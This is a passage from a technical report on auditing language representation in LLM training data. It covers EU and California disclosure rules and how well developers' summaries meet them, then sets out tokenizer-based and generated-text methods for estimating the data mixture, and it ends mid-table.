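On the form, providers list the top 10% of the domain names they crawled themselves, ranked by the amount of content taken from each. Small and medium-sized companies can list the top 5% or 1,000 names, whichever is fewer. With a complete list, an auditor could find the same sites in Common Crawl, run a language identifier over them and estimate the mix of languages. The estimate would be rough because providers need not say how much text came from each site, and many sites in small languages would have too little content to make the list.

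These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025. Under the European Commission's guidance, a provider that trains a model further on new data should update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant. The Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026. A provider that breaks them risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

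### California's AB 2013

California's law, known as AB 2013, has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers generative AI systems that developers have made available to Californians since the start of 2022, with exemptions for some security, aviation and defence systems. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, sets out what a developer must publish. The documentation has to describe:

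- the general sources and characteristics of the data;
- how the datasets serve the system's purpose;
- the approximate size of the data, as a range or an estimate;
- whether the data includes copyrighted or licensed material;
- whether it includes personal information or aggregate consumer information;
- whether the developer used synthetic data.

Only the first item could expose a representation gap. A developer might mention languages or countries among the "characteristics" of the data, but Sokhansanj's summary lists no separate item for them, and he notes that the law requires no reporting on bias. AB 2013 is weaker here than the EU template, which at least has a field for languages. But AB 2013 covers some models for which no EU summary is due until August 2027.

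California's AB 2013 requires a "high-level summary" but doesn't define how detailed it must be. Sokhansanj reported in January 2026 that the state's attorney general had neither issued guidance nor begun enforcement. The law has no penalty of its own, so the state would probably have to enforce it through its general unfair competition law. xAI, which develops the Grok models, has challenged AB 2013 in court. OpenAI and Anthropic have published documents that Sokhansanj describes as high-level and general, particularly OpenAI's.

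### How well developers have filled in the EU template

Large developers were slow to use the EU form. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* compared the form with what OpenAI, Google and Mistral published alongside new models in the second half of 2025, after the disclosure duty had taken effect. All three described their training data briefly, in far less detail than required.

Blankvoort and colleagues, from the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin and from Mozilla, then developed a way of grading the summaries. They broke the template down into 242 checks, such as whether the provider had named its crawler. Each check scores 1, 0.5 or 0, and more important checks carry more weight. The results feed into a transparency score, which combines clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness, and a usefulness score, which combines how easy the document is to access and to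 understand. Optional fields also count, so providers who volunteer more information score higher. One person graded each summary and a second verified the result, which is a weaker safeguard than two independent gradings.

A search in January 2026 found no summary from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. It found four from smaller developers, and a Microsoft document for the Phi-4 model that had a similar structure but was not labelled as a public summary. The summary for Apertus, a family of models from the Swiss AI Initiative, received the highest scores, with 92.9% for transparency and 97.1% for usefulness. The Phi-4 document received the lowest, with 33.3% and 24.5%. Microsoft had left out whole sections. Asked whether it had trained the model on public data, it wrote that "Microsoft follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

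The grades measure how well a developer completed the template, so a model can get a top grade even if readers can't find a language's share of the training data. Apertus earned an A and an A+ from Blankvoort and colleagues, but Islam and Zaman, who also used its technical report, gave it zero for language composition. The developers of Bielik, a Polish model, used an optional field to mention that their data included the Wikipedias in Silesian and Kashubian, two minority languages of Poland. They got only a C+ for usefulness, with their lowest marks for the sections on crawled websites and data processing.

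More summaries appeared as enforcement approached. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that the average grade was about C for transparency and between C− and D for usefulness. Most providers named Common Crawl without saying which version they used, although each version holds different pages. No provider listed the websites it had crawled. Those are the two fields an auditor could use to do their own count, so the omissions matter more for measuring representation than the average grades suggest.

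The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* now records 80 summaries, 64 of them graded, and lists 46 models whose summaries the lab believes are due but could not find. Small developers that publish their data, such as the French company Pleias, hold most of the top places. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta each have a C or C+ for transparency. The lab also cites a report by the news site Euractiv that the AI Office is investigating whether providers have complied.

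### What three summaries reveal about Breton

Breton is a Celtic language of north-western France, with far fewer speakers than French and no official status in the EU. To find out whether a leading model's training data under-represents Breton, someone could start with three summaries from 2026: OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra*, Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* for Claude Opus 5, and Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models*, which covers the Gemini 3 Pro family. The last row of the table gives grades from the AI Accountability Lab's *Overview of Quality Assessment Findings*.

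| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Languages named | English | English, Chinese, French, Spanish, Basque, Breton, Korean | None |
| Is Breton in the data? | Not stated | Yes | Not stated |
| Breton's share | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Large public datasets named | Common Crawl | Common Crawl | None |
| Crawled websites | Types only | Types only | Types only |
| Transparency / usefulness | 66% / 47% | 57% / 48% | 60% / 53% |

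Of the three, only Anthropic mentions Breton, which it gives as an example of a language with "comparably lower volumes". The phrase could refer to the amount of text or the number of speakers. Either way, it covers a huge range, because Anthropic also gives the example of Korean, which has hundreds of times as many speakers as Breton. Readers learn that the data contains some Breton and that Anthropic says it included such languages deliberately.

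OpenAI describes its data as having "strong English coverage and substantial representation across EU official languages", along with other languages from around the world. Breton would fall into that last group, if the data includes it at all. OpenAI has used the same description since its summary for GPT-5.2, whose data runs up to August 2025, including for GPT-5.5. Either the mix of languages has barely changed or the wording is too general to reflect a change. The AI Accountability Lab noted that the GPT-5.5 summary does not list the languages or give any national, regional or demographic detail.

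Later in its summary, OpenAI reports using specialised models to generate synthetic data for several purposes, including for languages with little training data. This may be more relevant to Breton, though OpenAI does not name the languages. If Breton is one of them, its share of the data could rise without the model being trained on any more text written by Breton speakers.

Google's description is the most ambitious of the three. Google writes that its models are trained to work with a breadth of languages "representative of the internet in general". If this phrase literally describes the training data, Breton's representation ratio against the web would be about 1. But Google does not specify which measure of the web it means, and English's share ranges from 20% to 50% depending on the measure. The sentence could also mean only that the models can handle the languages found online. Google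 uses one summary for a whole family of models, up to Gemini 3.5 Flash, so the summary would not show any differences between their training data.

The remaining fields do little to narrow the range. OpenAI and Anthropic both report more than 10 trillion tokens of text. If Breton made up 0.001% of that, there would be at least 100 million Breton tokens, and at a hundredth of that share there could be as few as 1 million. Both figures fit the summaries. A reader could look up Breton in Common Crawl, which both companies name, but neither states which versions it used or how much of the text it kept. A proper list of crawled domains would at least show whether the crawls included large sites with .bzh addresses, the suffix for Brittany, though many of those sites are in French.

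Of the three summaries, Anthropic's contains the most information about Breton but received the lowest transparency score. The AI Accountability Lab's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) criticises it for describing the training data only at a high level, a fair criticism of the document as a whole. The lab designed its grades mainly for people enforcing copyright and data protection rights, so an auditor of representation has to read the language fields directly.

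### How much weight the statements can bear

Outsiders cannot compare a public summary with the data, so a mistaken or dishonest summary could go undetected for years. The AI Accountability Lab grades summaries for correctness, but it cannot inspect a corpus to check, for example, whether Anthropic's contains any Breton. According to the Commission's notice, even the AI Office will not check the data work by work when it supervises the summary requirement, though it has separate, wider powers to obtain information.

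One reason to trust the summaries is that a provider is answerable for what it writes. The Commission expects the information to be accurate, comprehensive and given in good faith, and the possible fines are large enough to matter to any company. Whistleblowers and court cases can also reveal the facts. Anthropic did not have to name Breton, and doing so would have been a pointless risk if its data contained none. It is therefore reasonable to believe that the corpus includes some Breton, which a count of Common Crawl could not establish.

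Liability is less effective against vague statements. Nobody could prove that a language lacks "substantial representation" when the provider has not defined the term. A lawyer advising a developer would probably prefer that phrase to a table of percentages, because every figure could be wrong. The threat of a fine may therefore discourage developers from publishing the details that would make a summary useful. Meta published more about Llama 1's data sources, when no law required it, than OpenAI, Anthropic or Google now publishes about its own under the AI Act.

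Omissions are even harder to interpret. OpenAI does not mention Breton, but this is very weak evidence that its data lacks the language, because the form does not require a complete list. None of the three summaries contains an admission of a gap. Such an admission would be more credible than a claim of broad coverage, since a developer has little reason to make its data look worse than it is.

A specific statement can still be useful when an auditor has other evidence to compare it with. If tests of a Gemini model suggested that its training data held far less Breton than the web does, the auditor could ask the AI Office to find out what Google meant by its sentence about the internet. The office can demand corrections to a summary. Auditors have less leverage in California, where a developer can answer almost any complaint about missing detail by pointing out that the law requires only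 a high-level summary.

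## Estimating the mixture from a model's tokenizer

Auditors can estimate some of the percentages missing from developers' documents by studying a model's tokenizer. Many developers publish the tokenizer but keep the text they built it from secret. Hayase (2026) notes in *On Internal Interfaces in Machine Learning Systems* that estimates made from tokenizers are often the only public information about that text. Tokenizers are also easier to study than language models because their training method is public, takes little computation, runs on ordinary processors and gives the same result every time.

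### How byte-pair encoding records frequencies

Most language models use a tokenizer built by byte-pair encoding (BPE), which works as follows:

1. Split the text into words or similar short pieces. No token can span two pieces.
2. Split each piece into bytes, which are the first tokens.
3. Count every pair of neighbouring tokens and find the most frequent pair.
4. Join that pair into a single new token wherever it occurs, and add the merge to an ordered list.
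5. Recount the pairs and repeat until the vocabulary reaches the chosen size.

Suppose a text consists of "the" five times, "this" three times and "hen" twice. The pair "t" + "h" occurs eight times and "h" + "e" seven times, so the first merge creates "th". The "h" in "the" is now part of "th", so "h" + "e" remains only in "hen" and its count falls to two. The most frequent pair is now "th" + "e", with five occurrences, so the second merge creates "the".

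Each merge therefore shows that no other pair was more frequent in the developer's text at that step. In the tokenizer for OpenAI's GPT-4o, the 52nd merge joins a semicolon to a line break. Lines often end this way in many programming languages but rarely in ordinary prose, so Hayase and colleagues read the early merge as a sign that the text included a lot of code.

### From merges to shares

Their method, data mixture inference, turns thousands of these comparisons into an estimate of each category's share. The auditor first collects sample text for every category, such as each language, and applies the published merges to it in order, recounting the pairs after each one. If the developer's tokenizer merged pair m at a certain step, the shares must satisfy

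α₁c₁(m) + … + αₙcₙ(m) ≥ α₁c₁(p) + … + αₙcₙ(p), for every other pair p

Here α₁ to αₙ are the unknown shares of the n categories, which are nonnegative and add up to 1. The count cᵢ(m) is how often m occurs at that step in a fixed amount of the auditor's text from category i.

An invented example with two categories shows how the inequalities narrow the range of possible mixtures. The last two columns give the counts that two candidate mixtures would produce.

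| Pair | English | Python code | 50% Python | 70% Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "in" | 11 | 5 | 8.0 | 6.8 |
| Double space | 1 | 9 | 5.0 | 6.6 |
| Semicolon and line break | 0.1 | 9 | 4.55 | 6.33 |
| "th" | 12 | 3 | 7.5 | 5.7 |

Suppose the tokenizer merged the pairs in the order of the table, and that earlier merges leave the later counts unchanged. An even mixture is impossible, because "th" would then have come second. If Python's share is p, the combined counts are 11 − 6p, 1 + 8p, 0.1 + 8.9p and 12 − 9p. Two of the inequalities set the limits:

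- "in" came before the double space, so 11 − 6p ≥ 1 + 8p, which gives p ≤ 10 ÷ 14, or 71.4%;
- the semicolon and line break came before "th", so 0.1 + 8.9p ≥ 12 − 9p, which gives p ≥ 11.9 ÷ 17.9, or 66.5%.

Four merges are enough to place Python's share between 66.5% and 71.4%. Real tokenizers have tens of thousands of merges, and each merge adds an inequality for every competing pair.

The auditor's samples never match the developer's text exactly, so some of the inequalities usually contradict each other. If the English sample happened to contain "th" 16 times instead of 12, the third merge would require at least 72.6% Python, while the first would still allow at most 71.4%. Hayase and colleagues therefore add two slack variables, which measure how far an inequality falls short:

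v(t) + v(p) + α₁c₁(m) + … + αₙcₙ(m) ≥ α₁c₁(p) + … + αₙcₙ(p)

The variable v(t) belongs to merge step t and v(p) to the competing pair p, and neither can be negative. The program finds the shares that minimize the sum of all the slack variables. In the altered example, it would return 72.6%, which violates the first inequality by 0.16, rather than 71.4%, which would violate the third by 0.26. A pair that is unusually common in the auditor's samples can violate inequalities at many steps, and a single v(p) accounts for all of those violations.

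The inequalities and the objective are sums of unknowns multiplied by fixed numbers, so this is a linear program, which standard software can solve exactly. The full program can have tens of billions of inequalities, so Hayase and colleagues start with a small set, solve it, add the inequalities that the solution violates, and repeat until the solution violates none. This took up to a day for the hardest commercial tokenizers.

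### How accurate the estimates are

Hayase and colleagues tested the method on tokenizers whose data they knew. For each setting, they drew random shares for the categories and trained 100 tokenizers, each on 10 gigabytes of text. They report the base-10 logarithm of the mean squared error, so raising 10 to that number and taking the square root gives a typical error in a category's share. The result with 112 languages was −7.69, which gives a typical error of 10^(−3.845), or about 0.014 percentage points.

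| Test | Log error | Typical error in a share (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 112 languages | −7.69 | 0.014 |
| 5 languages | −7.30 | 0.022 |
| 5 programming languages | −6.46 | 0.06 |
| 5 domains (web, books, Wikipedia, academic papers, code) | −3.74 | 1.3 |
| 10 languages, tokenizers built from characters instead of bytes | −4.09 | 0.9 |
| 10 languages, reference text from another domain | −3.53 | 1.7 |
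| 112 languages, counting each language's tokens in the vocabulary | −4.46 | 0.6 |
| 112 languages, random guessing | −3.82 | 1.2 |

Counting the tokens that belong to each language is simpler, but only about twice as accurate as guessing. The order of the merges therefore contains far more information than the unordered vocabulary does.

An error of 0.014 percentage points would be small enough to detect Icelandic at its 0.038% share of Common Crawl, but the test was unusually favourable because the auditor's samples came from the same web corpus as the tokenizers' text. With 112 languages and 10 gigabytes, each language needed 89 megabytes on average, but the corpus held only 31 megabytes of Breton and 1 megabyte of Swahili. Hayase and colleagues repeated scarce text to make up the difference, so for the smallest languages the tokenizer and the auditor must have used largely the same documents,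 an overlap a real auditor would not have.

The error of 1.7 points is a better guide to accuracy when the reference text differs from the training data. In that test, the tokenizers were trained on web pages in ten languages, while the auditor's counts came from Wikipedia. An auditor could still tell a language with 20% of the text from one with 5%, but could not tell 0.5% from zero. Beyond a certain amount, adding more Wikipedia text made the estimates worse.

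Missing categories also cause errors. When Hayase and colleagues withheld between one and 50 of the 112 languages from the solver, its estimates for the others became less accurate but remained better than guessing. Because the estimated shares must add up to 100%, the solver counts text in a missing language toward the shares of the listed languages.

### Commercial tokenizers from GPT-2 to GPT-4o

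In 2024 Hayase and colleagues applied the method to ten published tokenizers, using 116 categories of data: 111 languages, four kinds of English text, and code. The table gives the estimated percentages for seven of the tokenizers. "Other languages" includes Arabic and Hindi.

| Tokenizer | English | Code | Other languages | Arabic | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | 99 | 1 | 0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
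| GPT-3.5 (2022) | 34 | 63 | 3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| LLaMA (2023) | 49 | 19 | 32 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude 1 and 2 (2023) | 39 | 57 | 4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemma (2024) | 46 | 26 | 28 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 28 | 33 | 39 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| Mistral NeMo (2024) | 35 | 18 | 47 | 4.8 | 1.0 |

The training data for OpenAI's tokenizers went from 99% English to 39% non-English in five years. A single figure for non-English text can mislead, though. Almost a third of the training data for Meta's LLaMA tokenizer was non-English, but nearly all of that was in Latin or Cyrillic script, and the estimates for Chinese, Arabic and Hindi were all 0.0%.

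To turn these figures into representation ratios, an auditor first has to remove the code, which has no speaker population to compare it with. Arabic makes up 1.6% of the GPT-4o sample, or 2.4% of the part that is not code (1.6 ÷ 67.2). Arabic speakers are 5.2% of internet users, so the ratio is 0.46. The same calculation gives 1.13 for Mistral NeMo. These are shares of bytes, so the auditor also has to correct them for the byte premium. In the GPT-4o sample, Georgian has an estimated 0.8% and Polish 0.5%, but dividing by Georgian's premium of 4.34 reduces its share to about 0.18%. Polish needs little correction because it uses Latin letters.

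The smallest estimates are much less credible. For GPT-4o, Hayase and colleagues put Breton at 0.1%, although it made up less than 0.001% of the web corpus they used for reference. To reach 0.1%, OpenAI would have had to raise its share more than a hundredfold. They put Lojban, an invented language with very few users, at 0.2%, the same as Icelandic. For LLaMA, they estimated 0.6% Low German and 0.0% Croatian, but Meta's list of the Wikipedia languages in its data includes Croatian and not Low German. Noise probably explains much of this, since related languages share many letter pairs and the reference samples were small. Estimates for languages with their own script, such as Georgian, are probably more reliable, because hardly any other text contains their letters.

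### Later methods

Two later methods use the numbering of tokens instead of comparing pairs. BPE tokens are normally numbered in the order they were created, and tokens with low numbers tend to be common. *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* (2025) fits one curve to this relationship to estimate how common certain Chinese phrases were. In *Can Released LLM Vocabularies Support Token-Level Estimation of Hidden Corpora?*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) find that the relationship has a similar shape for different languages and domains. They then fit several curves to public text and use them to estimate every token's share of the secret text. Finally, they divide each share among the categories according to where the token occurs in public text, and add up the shares for each category.

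Zhang and colleagues, who include members of Alibaba's Qwen team, also retested the linear program. On tokenizers built from equal amounts of English, French, Chinese and Japanese, its average relative error was 9.1%, compared with about 3% for their own method. With four domains, the figures were 15.1% and about 5%. In the original five-language test, the linear program's typical error was 0.022 points on an average share of 20%, or about 0.1% in relative terms. A likely reason for the larger errors in the retest is that the reference text and the tokenizers' text no longer came from the same collection, as they never would in a real audit.

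SmolLM, a small open model, provides a more realistic test because its developers published both the tokenizer and the corpus. The linear program's error was 9.1%, and the newer method's was about 6%. The corpus had only three components, the smallest with a share of 1.6%, so the test gives little evidence of how well either method would measure a language with a share of 0.01%.

A different approach tests whether the developer's sample included one particular dataset. *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* (Jain, Upman and Gowda, 2026) trains between 8 and 20 comparison tokenizers on known text and looks for rare tokens that the dataset uses often. A common word becomes a token whether or not the dataset was included, but an unusual name may become one only because the dataset repeated it. An auditor might use this test to establish that the sample included a Welsh newspaper's archive, but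 not to estimate how much of the sample was Welsh.

### Which current models have public tokenizers

OpenAI still maintains tiktoken, its public library of tokenizers, and released Jain's *tiktoken 0.14.0* (2026) in August. According to docs.rs' *tiktoken-rs 0.11.0*, the documentation for a third-party version, the GPT-5 series uses the same tokenizer as GPT-4o. The documentation does not cover GPT-6. Zhang and colleagues point out that the vocabularies of Alibaba's Qwen and China's DeepSeek are also public, but their training data is not. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) lists a downloadable tokenizer for Google's Gemini, and Hayase and colleagues believe that Gemma's tokenizer is a shortened version of it.

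Anthropic has not published a tokenizer since Claude 2, but it offers a service that counts the tokens in text that customers submit. *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons* (Willison, 2026) uses this service to compare Claude Opus 4.7, which has a new tokenizer, with earlier models. An unofficial counter on PyPI, a site for sharing Python software, treats later releases up to Claude Fable 5 as using the same vocabulary as Opus 4.7.

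How efficiently a tokenizer encodes a language, measured by token counts, is weak evidence of that language's share of the data. Languages with more text in the sample usually need fewer tokens, but Hayase and colleagues found that two languages encoded equally efficiently could differ about tenfold in their share. In the test with 112 languages, estimates based on efficiency had a typical error of 0.8 points, compared with 1.2 for guessing.

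Other developers could also make their tokenizers less informative. *Train It and Forget It* (2025) argues that a model can run without the list of merges, so a developer could publish only the vocabulary. The developer would also have to shuffle the token numbers before training the model, because an auditor can reconstruct the merges from a vocabulary numbered in order of creation. Another option is to replace BPE with Unigram, which *TokSuite* (2025) describes. Unigram starts with a large set of possible tokens and removes the least useful ones, so it leaves no list of merges to analyse.

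### When the tokenizer's data differs from the model's

All these estimates describe the sample used to train the tokenizer. Hayase and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates apply to the pretraining data only as far as the two are alike. Meta published a breakdown of the pretraining data for LLaMA, the first Llama model, which allows a direct comparison.

| Category | Tokenizer sample (estimate) | Pretraining data (Meta) |
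|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 11.3% | 82% |
| Books | 23.1% | 4.5% |
| Code | 19.2% | 4.5% |
| Wikipedia | 6.7% (English only) | 4.5% (20 languages) |
| Academic papers | 8.0% | 2.5% |
| Languages other than English | 31.7% | No separate figure |

An auditor who relied on the tokenizer would have overestimated the share of books by a factor of about five. Hayase and colleagues suggest that Meta built the tokenizer from a mixture with more books than the pretraining data, because the vocabulary in books is more standard. But *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* lists the pretraining data as the source of LLaMA's tokenizer. Both could be right if Meta used the same sources in different proportions.

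The method may account for part of the gap. It separates books from web pages much less precisely than it separates languages, and LLaMA's tokenizer is character-based, a type that gives larger errors. The estimated share of books was between 7% and 26% for all ten tokenizers. It was 15.4% for GPT-2, although OpenAI built that corpus from web pages linked on Reddit and did not deliberately add books. Some well-edited web pages may resemble books more than they resemble the auditor's sample of the web. Still, the gap of nearly 19 points is far larger than the errors in any of the controlled tests.

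The figure for other languages is stronger evidence of a mismatch. *LLaMA* (2023) reports that Meta removed non-English pages from its Common Crawl data, and C4 is an English corpus. Most of the non-English pretraining text must therefore have come from Wikipedia, which supplied only 4.5% of the total in all 20 languages. The tokenizer estimate is seven times that. Languages are what the method distinguishes best, so the likeliest explanation is that Meta deliberately gave other languages more weight when it built the tokenizer. (Researchers can also estimate LLaMA's mixture from the text it generates, which does not depend on this sample.)

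Developers also reuse tokenizers when the data changes. Llama 2 kept LLaMA's tokenizer despite its new mix of pretraining data. GPT-3 used GPT-2's tokenizer, which implies that less than 1% of the text was in languages other than English, but the published figure for GPT-3's training data is 7.35%. The GPT-5 models share a tokenizer with GPT-4o, so analyzing that tokenizer can't show whether OpenAI's data changed between the two.

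For Llama 3, Meta copied the first 100,000 merges from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 tokenizer and added 27,744 of its own, so most of the list reflects OpenAI's text. Meta's additions came from text that was an estimated 48.5% non-English, while Meta described the pretraining data as more than 5% non-English. A developer has good reason to use a larger share of non-English text for the tokenizer than for the model, since a language with few tokens of its own takes more tokens to write, which makes the model slower and more expensive to use in that language.

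The tokenizer overstated the share of other languages for LLaMA and understated it for GPT-3, so auditors cannot apply a standard correction. It is safer to treat the tokenizer as an indicator of the developer's priorities, as Hayase and colleagues do. In the GPT-4o sample, 68 languages each made up at least 0.1% of the text, probably because OpenAI was planning for models that would serve those languages. The estimate of 0.0% for Hindi suggests that LLaMA's developers were not planning for Hindi speakers, even if the pretraining data later included some Hindi.

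### Why the method hardly reaches groups of people

The linear program can separate two categories only if their letter pairs have different frequencies. Suppose an auditor entered text by women and text by men as separate categories, and every pair was equally common in both. Each inequality would then depend only on the sum of the two shares. Splits of 10% and 40% or of 25% and 25% would fit equally well, however many merges the auditor used.

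In practice the frequencies would differ a little, because people write about different subjects and in different styles. Books and web pages differ in these ways too, yet the typical error for domains was 1.3 percentage points even with ideal reference text. African American Language makes up at most 0.12% of the open web corpora in which researchers have measured it, which is less than a tenth of that error. The auditor would also need a large body of text known to be by each group, and labelling authors raises ethical and practical problems.

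Individual tokens can reveal more about a text's subject. *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* found that, in the vocabulary GPT-4o shares with several other OpenAI models, over 40% of the Chinese tokens longer than two characters referred to pornography or online gambling. Such text would do little to represent ordinary Chinese speakers, and a count by language would miss the problem. The paper also estimates that pages related to a single performer made up about 0.5% of GPT-4o's training data. This is hard to reconcile with Hayase and colleagues' estimate that all Chinese text made up 0.8% of the tokenizer's sample. The units differ (pages and bytes), but at least one of the figures is probably far off.

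An auditor could use the same approach to estimate how often words such as "women" or "Muslim" occurred, if each is a single token. The estimates would be rough. In a test on the tokenizer of Pythia, an open model, Zhang and colleagues report an average error of 4.9% in the logarithm of a token's share. For a word that makes up 0.001% of the text, an error of that size means the estimate is too high or too low by a factor of about 1.8. Even an exact count would show only how often a group is mentioned, and it would include hostile mentions.

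## Estimating the mixture from text the model generates

A tokenizer reflects only the text its developer sampled to build it. The text a model generates depends on the full pretraining data, because pretraining teaches the model to continue text as its training data did. If 5% of the training documents were computer code, a model that had learned the data perfectly would produce code about 5% of the time when started from an empty prompt. An auditor could therefore generate thousands of texts, sort them into categories and use the share in each category to estimate the data mixture.

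### Starting from an empty prompt

Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, studied 92 open models, few of which came with their full pretraining data. They gave each model only the token that marks the start of a text, and generated 5,000 to 10,000 texts. They sampled at temperature 1, which means picking each token with the probability the model assigns to it. GPT-4o-mini then sorted the texts into domains such as web pages, code and books. Its labels matched a human annotator's on 85.8% of 258 texts from open corpora.

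The method was checked by comparing the generated shares with the actual shares for models trained on three open corpora. The correlation was 0.916 for web content, 0.832 for reference works, 0.824 for academic text, 0.679 for code and only 0.374 for books.

A high correlation shows that models with more web text in their data also generate more of it, but not that the estimated shares are right, since a method that always reported half the true share would also have a perfect correlation. The reported p-values imply that the check covered about 28 models, but with three corpora there were only three different mixtures.

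An empty prompt produces the start of a document, so the estimate is closer to a share of documents than to a share of tokens. This may explain the weak result for books. If books average 100,000 tokens and web pages 1,000, books that supply 10% of the tokens are about 0.1% of the documents.

In *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, Mansour and Heckel (2024) estimated each source's share of the training data for two small models whose developers had published the exact mixture, one with four sources and one with seven. They prompted each model with a single random token, generated 2,048 texts and classified them by source. The estimates were close for most sources, although the classifier labeled some Common Crawl text as C4. When they ran the seven-source classifier on text from the four-source model, it attributed almost none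 of the text to scientific preprints or Stack Exchange, neither of which was in that model's data. This is encouraging for auditors who want to know whether a source is missing. But Mansour and Heckel had trained the classifier on the same dataset as the models, which auditors cannot do when the data is secret.

### Correcting for confused categories

Classifiers make mistakes on generated text too, and the mistakes distort small shares most. Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *LLMSurgeon*, extend the two-category correction used for open corpora to any number of categories. Their method has four steps:

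1. Collect reference documents whose categories are known, and train a classifier on them. Luo and colleagues used 5,000 documents per category.
2. Run the classifier on other reference documents and record its errors in a table called a confusion matrix, C. The entry C(i, j) is the average probability that the classifier gives to category j when the text really belongs to category i.
3. Generate text from the model with neutral prompts, and average the classifier's probabilities for each category. These averages, p̄, are the observed shares.
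4. Find the true shares, π, that best explain the observed ones.

The last step relies on the label shift assumption: generated code, for example, must look the same to the classifier as the reference code. If so, each category adds to the observed shares in proportion to its true share:

p̄(j) ≈ π₁C(1, j) + … + πₖC(k, j), for each of the k categories

In matrix notation this is p̄ ≈ Cᵀπ. Solving it directly can give negative shares, because the samples are noisy. Luo and colleagues therefore look for the shares that minimise the sum of squared differences,

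‖Cᵀπ − p̄‖²,

subject to the conditions that no share is negative and that they all add up to 1.

An invented example with three similar languages shows the effect. The table gives the classifier's confusion matrix.

| True language | Labelled Spanish | Labelled Galician | Labelled Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 95% | 4% | 1% |
| Galician | 15% | 75% | 10% |
| Portuguese | 1% | 4% | 95% |

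Suppose a model's output is 60% Spanish, 2% Galician and 38% Portuguese. The classifier will label 0.60 × 4% + 0.02 × 75% + 0.38 × 4% = 5.4% of it Galician, nearly three times the true figure. It will label 57.7% Spanish and 36.9% Portuguese. Given these three shares and the matrix, the calculation recovers the true 60%, 2% and 38%.

The correction is fragile for the smallest category, because a small departure from label shift in a large language can double a small language's estimated share or reduce it to zero. If the model's Spanish were slightly unusual, so that the classifier labelled 6% of it Galician instead of 4%, the Galician estimate would be 3.7%. If the classifier labelled only 1% of it Galician, the estimate would be zero.

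Even a perfect correction for the classifier's errors recovers only the mixture of the generated text. Luo and colleagues distinguish this from the mixture of the training data, α, and acknowledge that the two can differ. If a model generates a smaller share of Galician text than its training data contained, the correction will not reveal the difference.

### Results for eight open models

Luo and colleagues tested the method on eight models with documented mixtures. They score each estimate by its overlap with the documented shares:

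overlap = 1 − ½ × (sum over all categories of |documented share − estimated share|)

The general-purpose models were trained on six categories of data: web pages, GitHub, Wikipedia, books, the preprint site ArXiv and Stack Exchange. GPT-Neo and the two Pythia models were trained on 17 categories, and StarCoder, a model for programming, was trained on 87 programming languages.

| Model | Categories | Raw classification | With correction | Best membership-based method |
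|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 6 | 93.4% | 95.1% | 40.1% |
| OLMo-1B | 6 | 92.8% | 94.5% | 48.1% |
| LLaMA-65B | 6 | 93.4% | 94.3% | 46.5% |
| Amber | 6 | 77.4% | 78.9% | 41.6% |
| Pythia-12B | 17 | Not reported | 66.0% | 52.9% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 17 | Not reported | 63.2% | 55.7% |
| GPT-Neo | 17 | Not reported | 61.9% | 58.8% |
| StarCoder | 87 | 26.5% | 30.4% | 27.5% |

Correction improves on raw classification by one to four percentage points. The choice of classifier matters more. For LLaMA-7B, the overlap ranged from 83% with the weakest of four classifiers to 95% with the strongest.

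The last column comes from 11 methods, mostly membership inference tests, that Luo and colleagues adapted as a comparison. They ran each test on 5,000 documents per category and turned the number of positive results into shares. This had little chance of working because if a model's data included both Wikipedia and the web, a test will flag a similar fraction of the documents sampled from each, even if the web's share was much larger. The estimated shares therefore come out close to equal for every category. Assuming equal shares would score 35.1% for LLaMA-7B, and four of the 11 methods scored between 35.0% and 35.2%. For the Pythia models, equal shares would score 52.3%, so the corrected estimates were only 11 to 14 points better than a guess made with no information.

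A more demanding baseline is to generate no text and assume that every developer uses the mixture Meta published for LLaMA. That guess would score 90.7% for OLMo-1B, below the method's 94.5%, but 81.2% for Amber, above the method's 78.9%. Many developers use broadly similar mixtures, so a high overlap can come from knowing what a typical mixture looks like.

An audit is most useful when the mixture is unusual. Luo and colleagues trained small models on three mixtures of their own. The overlap was 87.5% for a mixture dominated by web pages, 75.6% for a balanced one and 50.2% for one that was 70% books. They treated C4 and Common Crawl as separate categories in these tests, which probably lowered all three scores.

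For LLaMA, generated text gives much more accurate estimates of the domain mixture than the tokenizer, which suggested 11.3% web pages and 23.1% books. Using text generated by LLaMA-7B, Luo and colleagues estimated 81.58% web pages and 4.47% books, almost identical to the documented 81.59% and 4.48%. The match for books is partly luck, since LLaMA-65B has the same documented mixture but gave an estimate of 7.21%. The test also favoured the method, because the reference text came from SlimPajama, a refined version of a public attempt to reproduce LLaMA's data. The test had no separate category for other languages, so it cannot show how much of LLaMA's pretraining data was non-English, which is where the tokenizer and Meta's documents disagree most.

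### High scores and small categories

The overall score gives little information about small categories, which matter most for under-representation. The table compares the documented and estimated percentages for two of the OLMo models. OLMo-3 is the stricter test, because Luo and colleagues fixed all their settings before trying their method on it.

| Category | OLMo-1B, documented | OLMo-1B, estimated | OLMo-3, documented | OLMo-3, estimated |
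|---|---|---|---|---|
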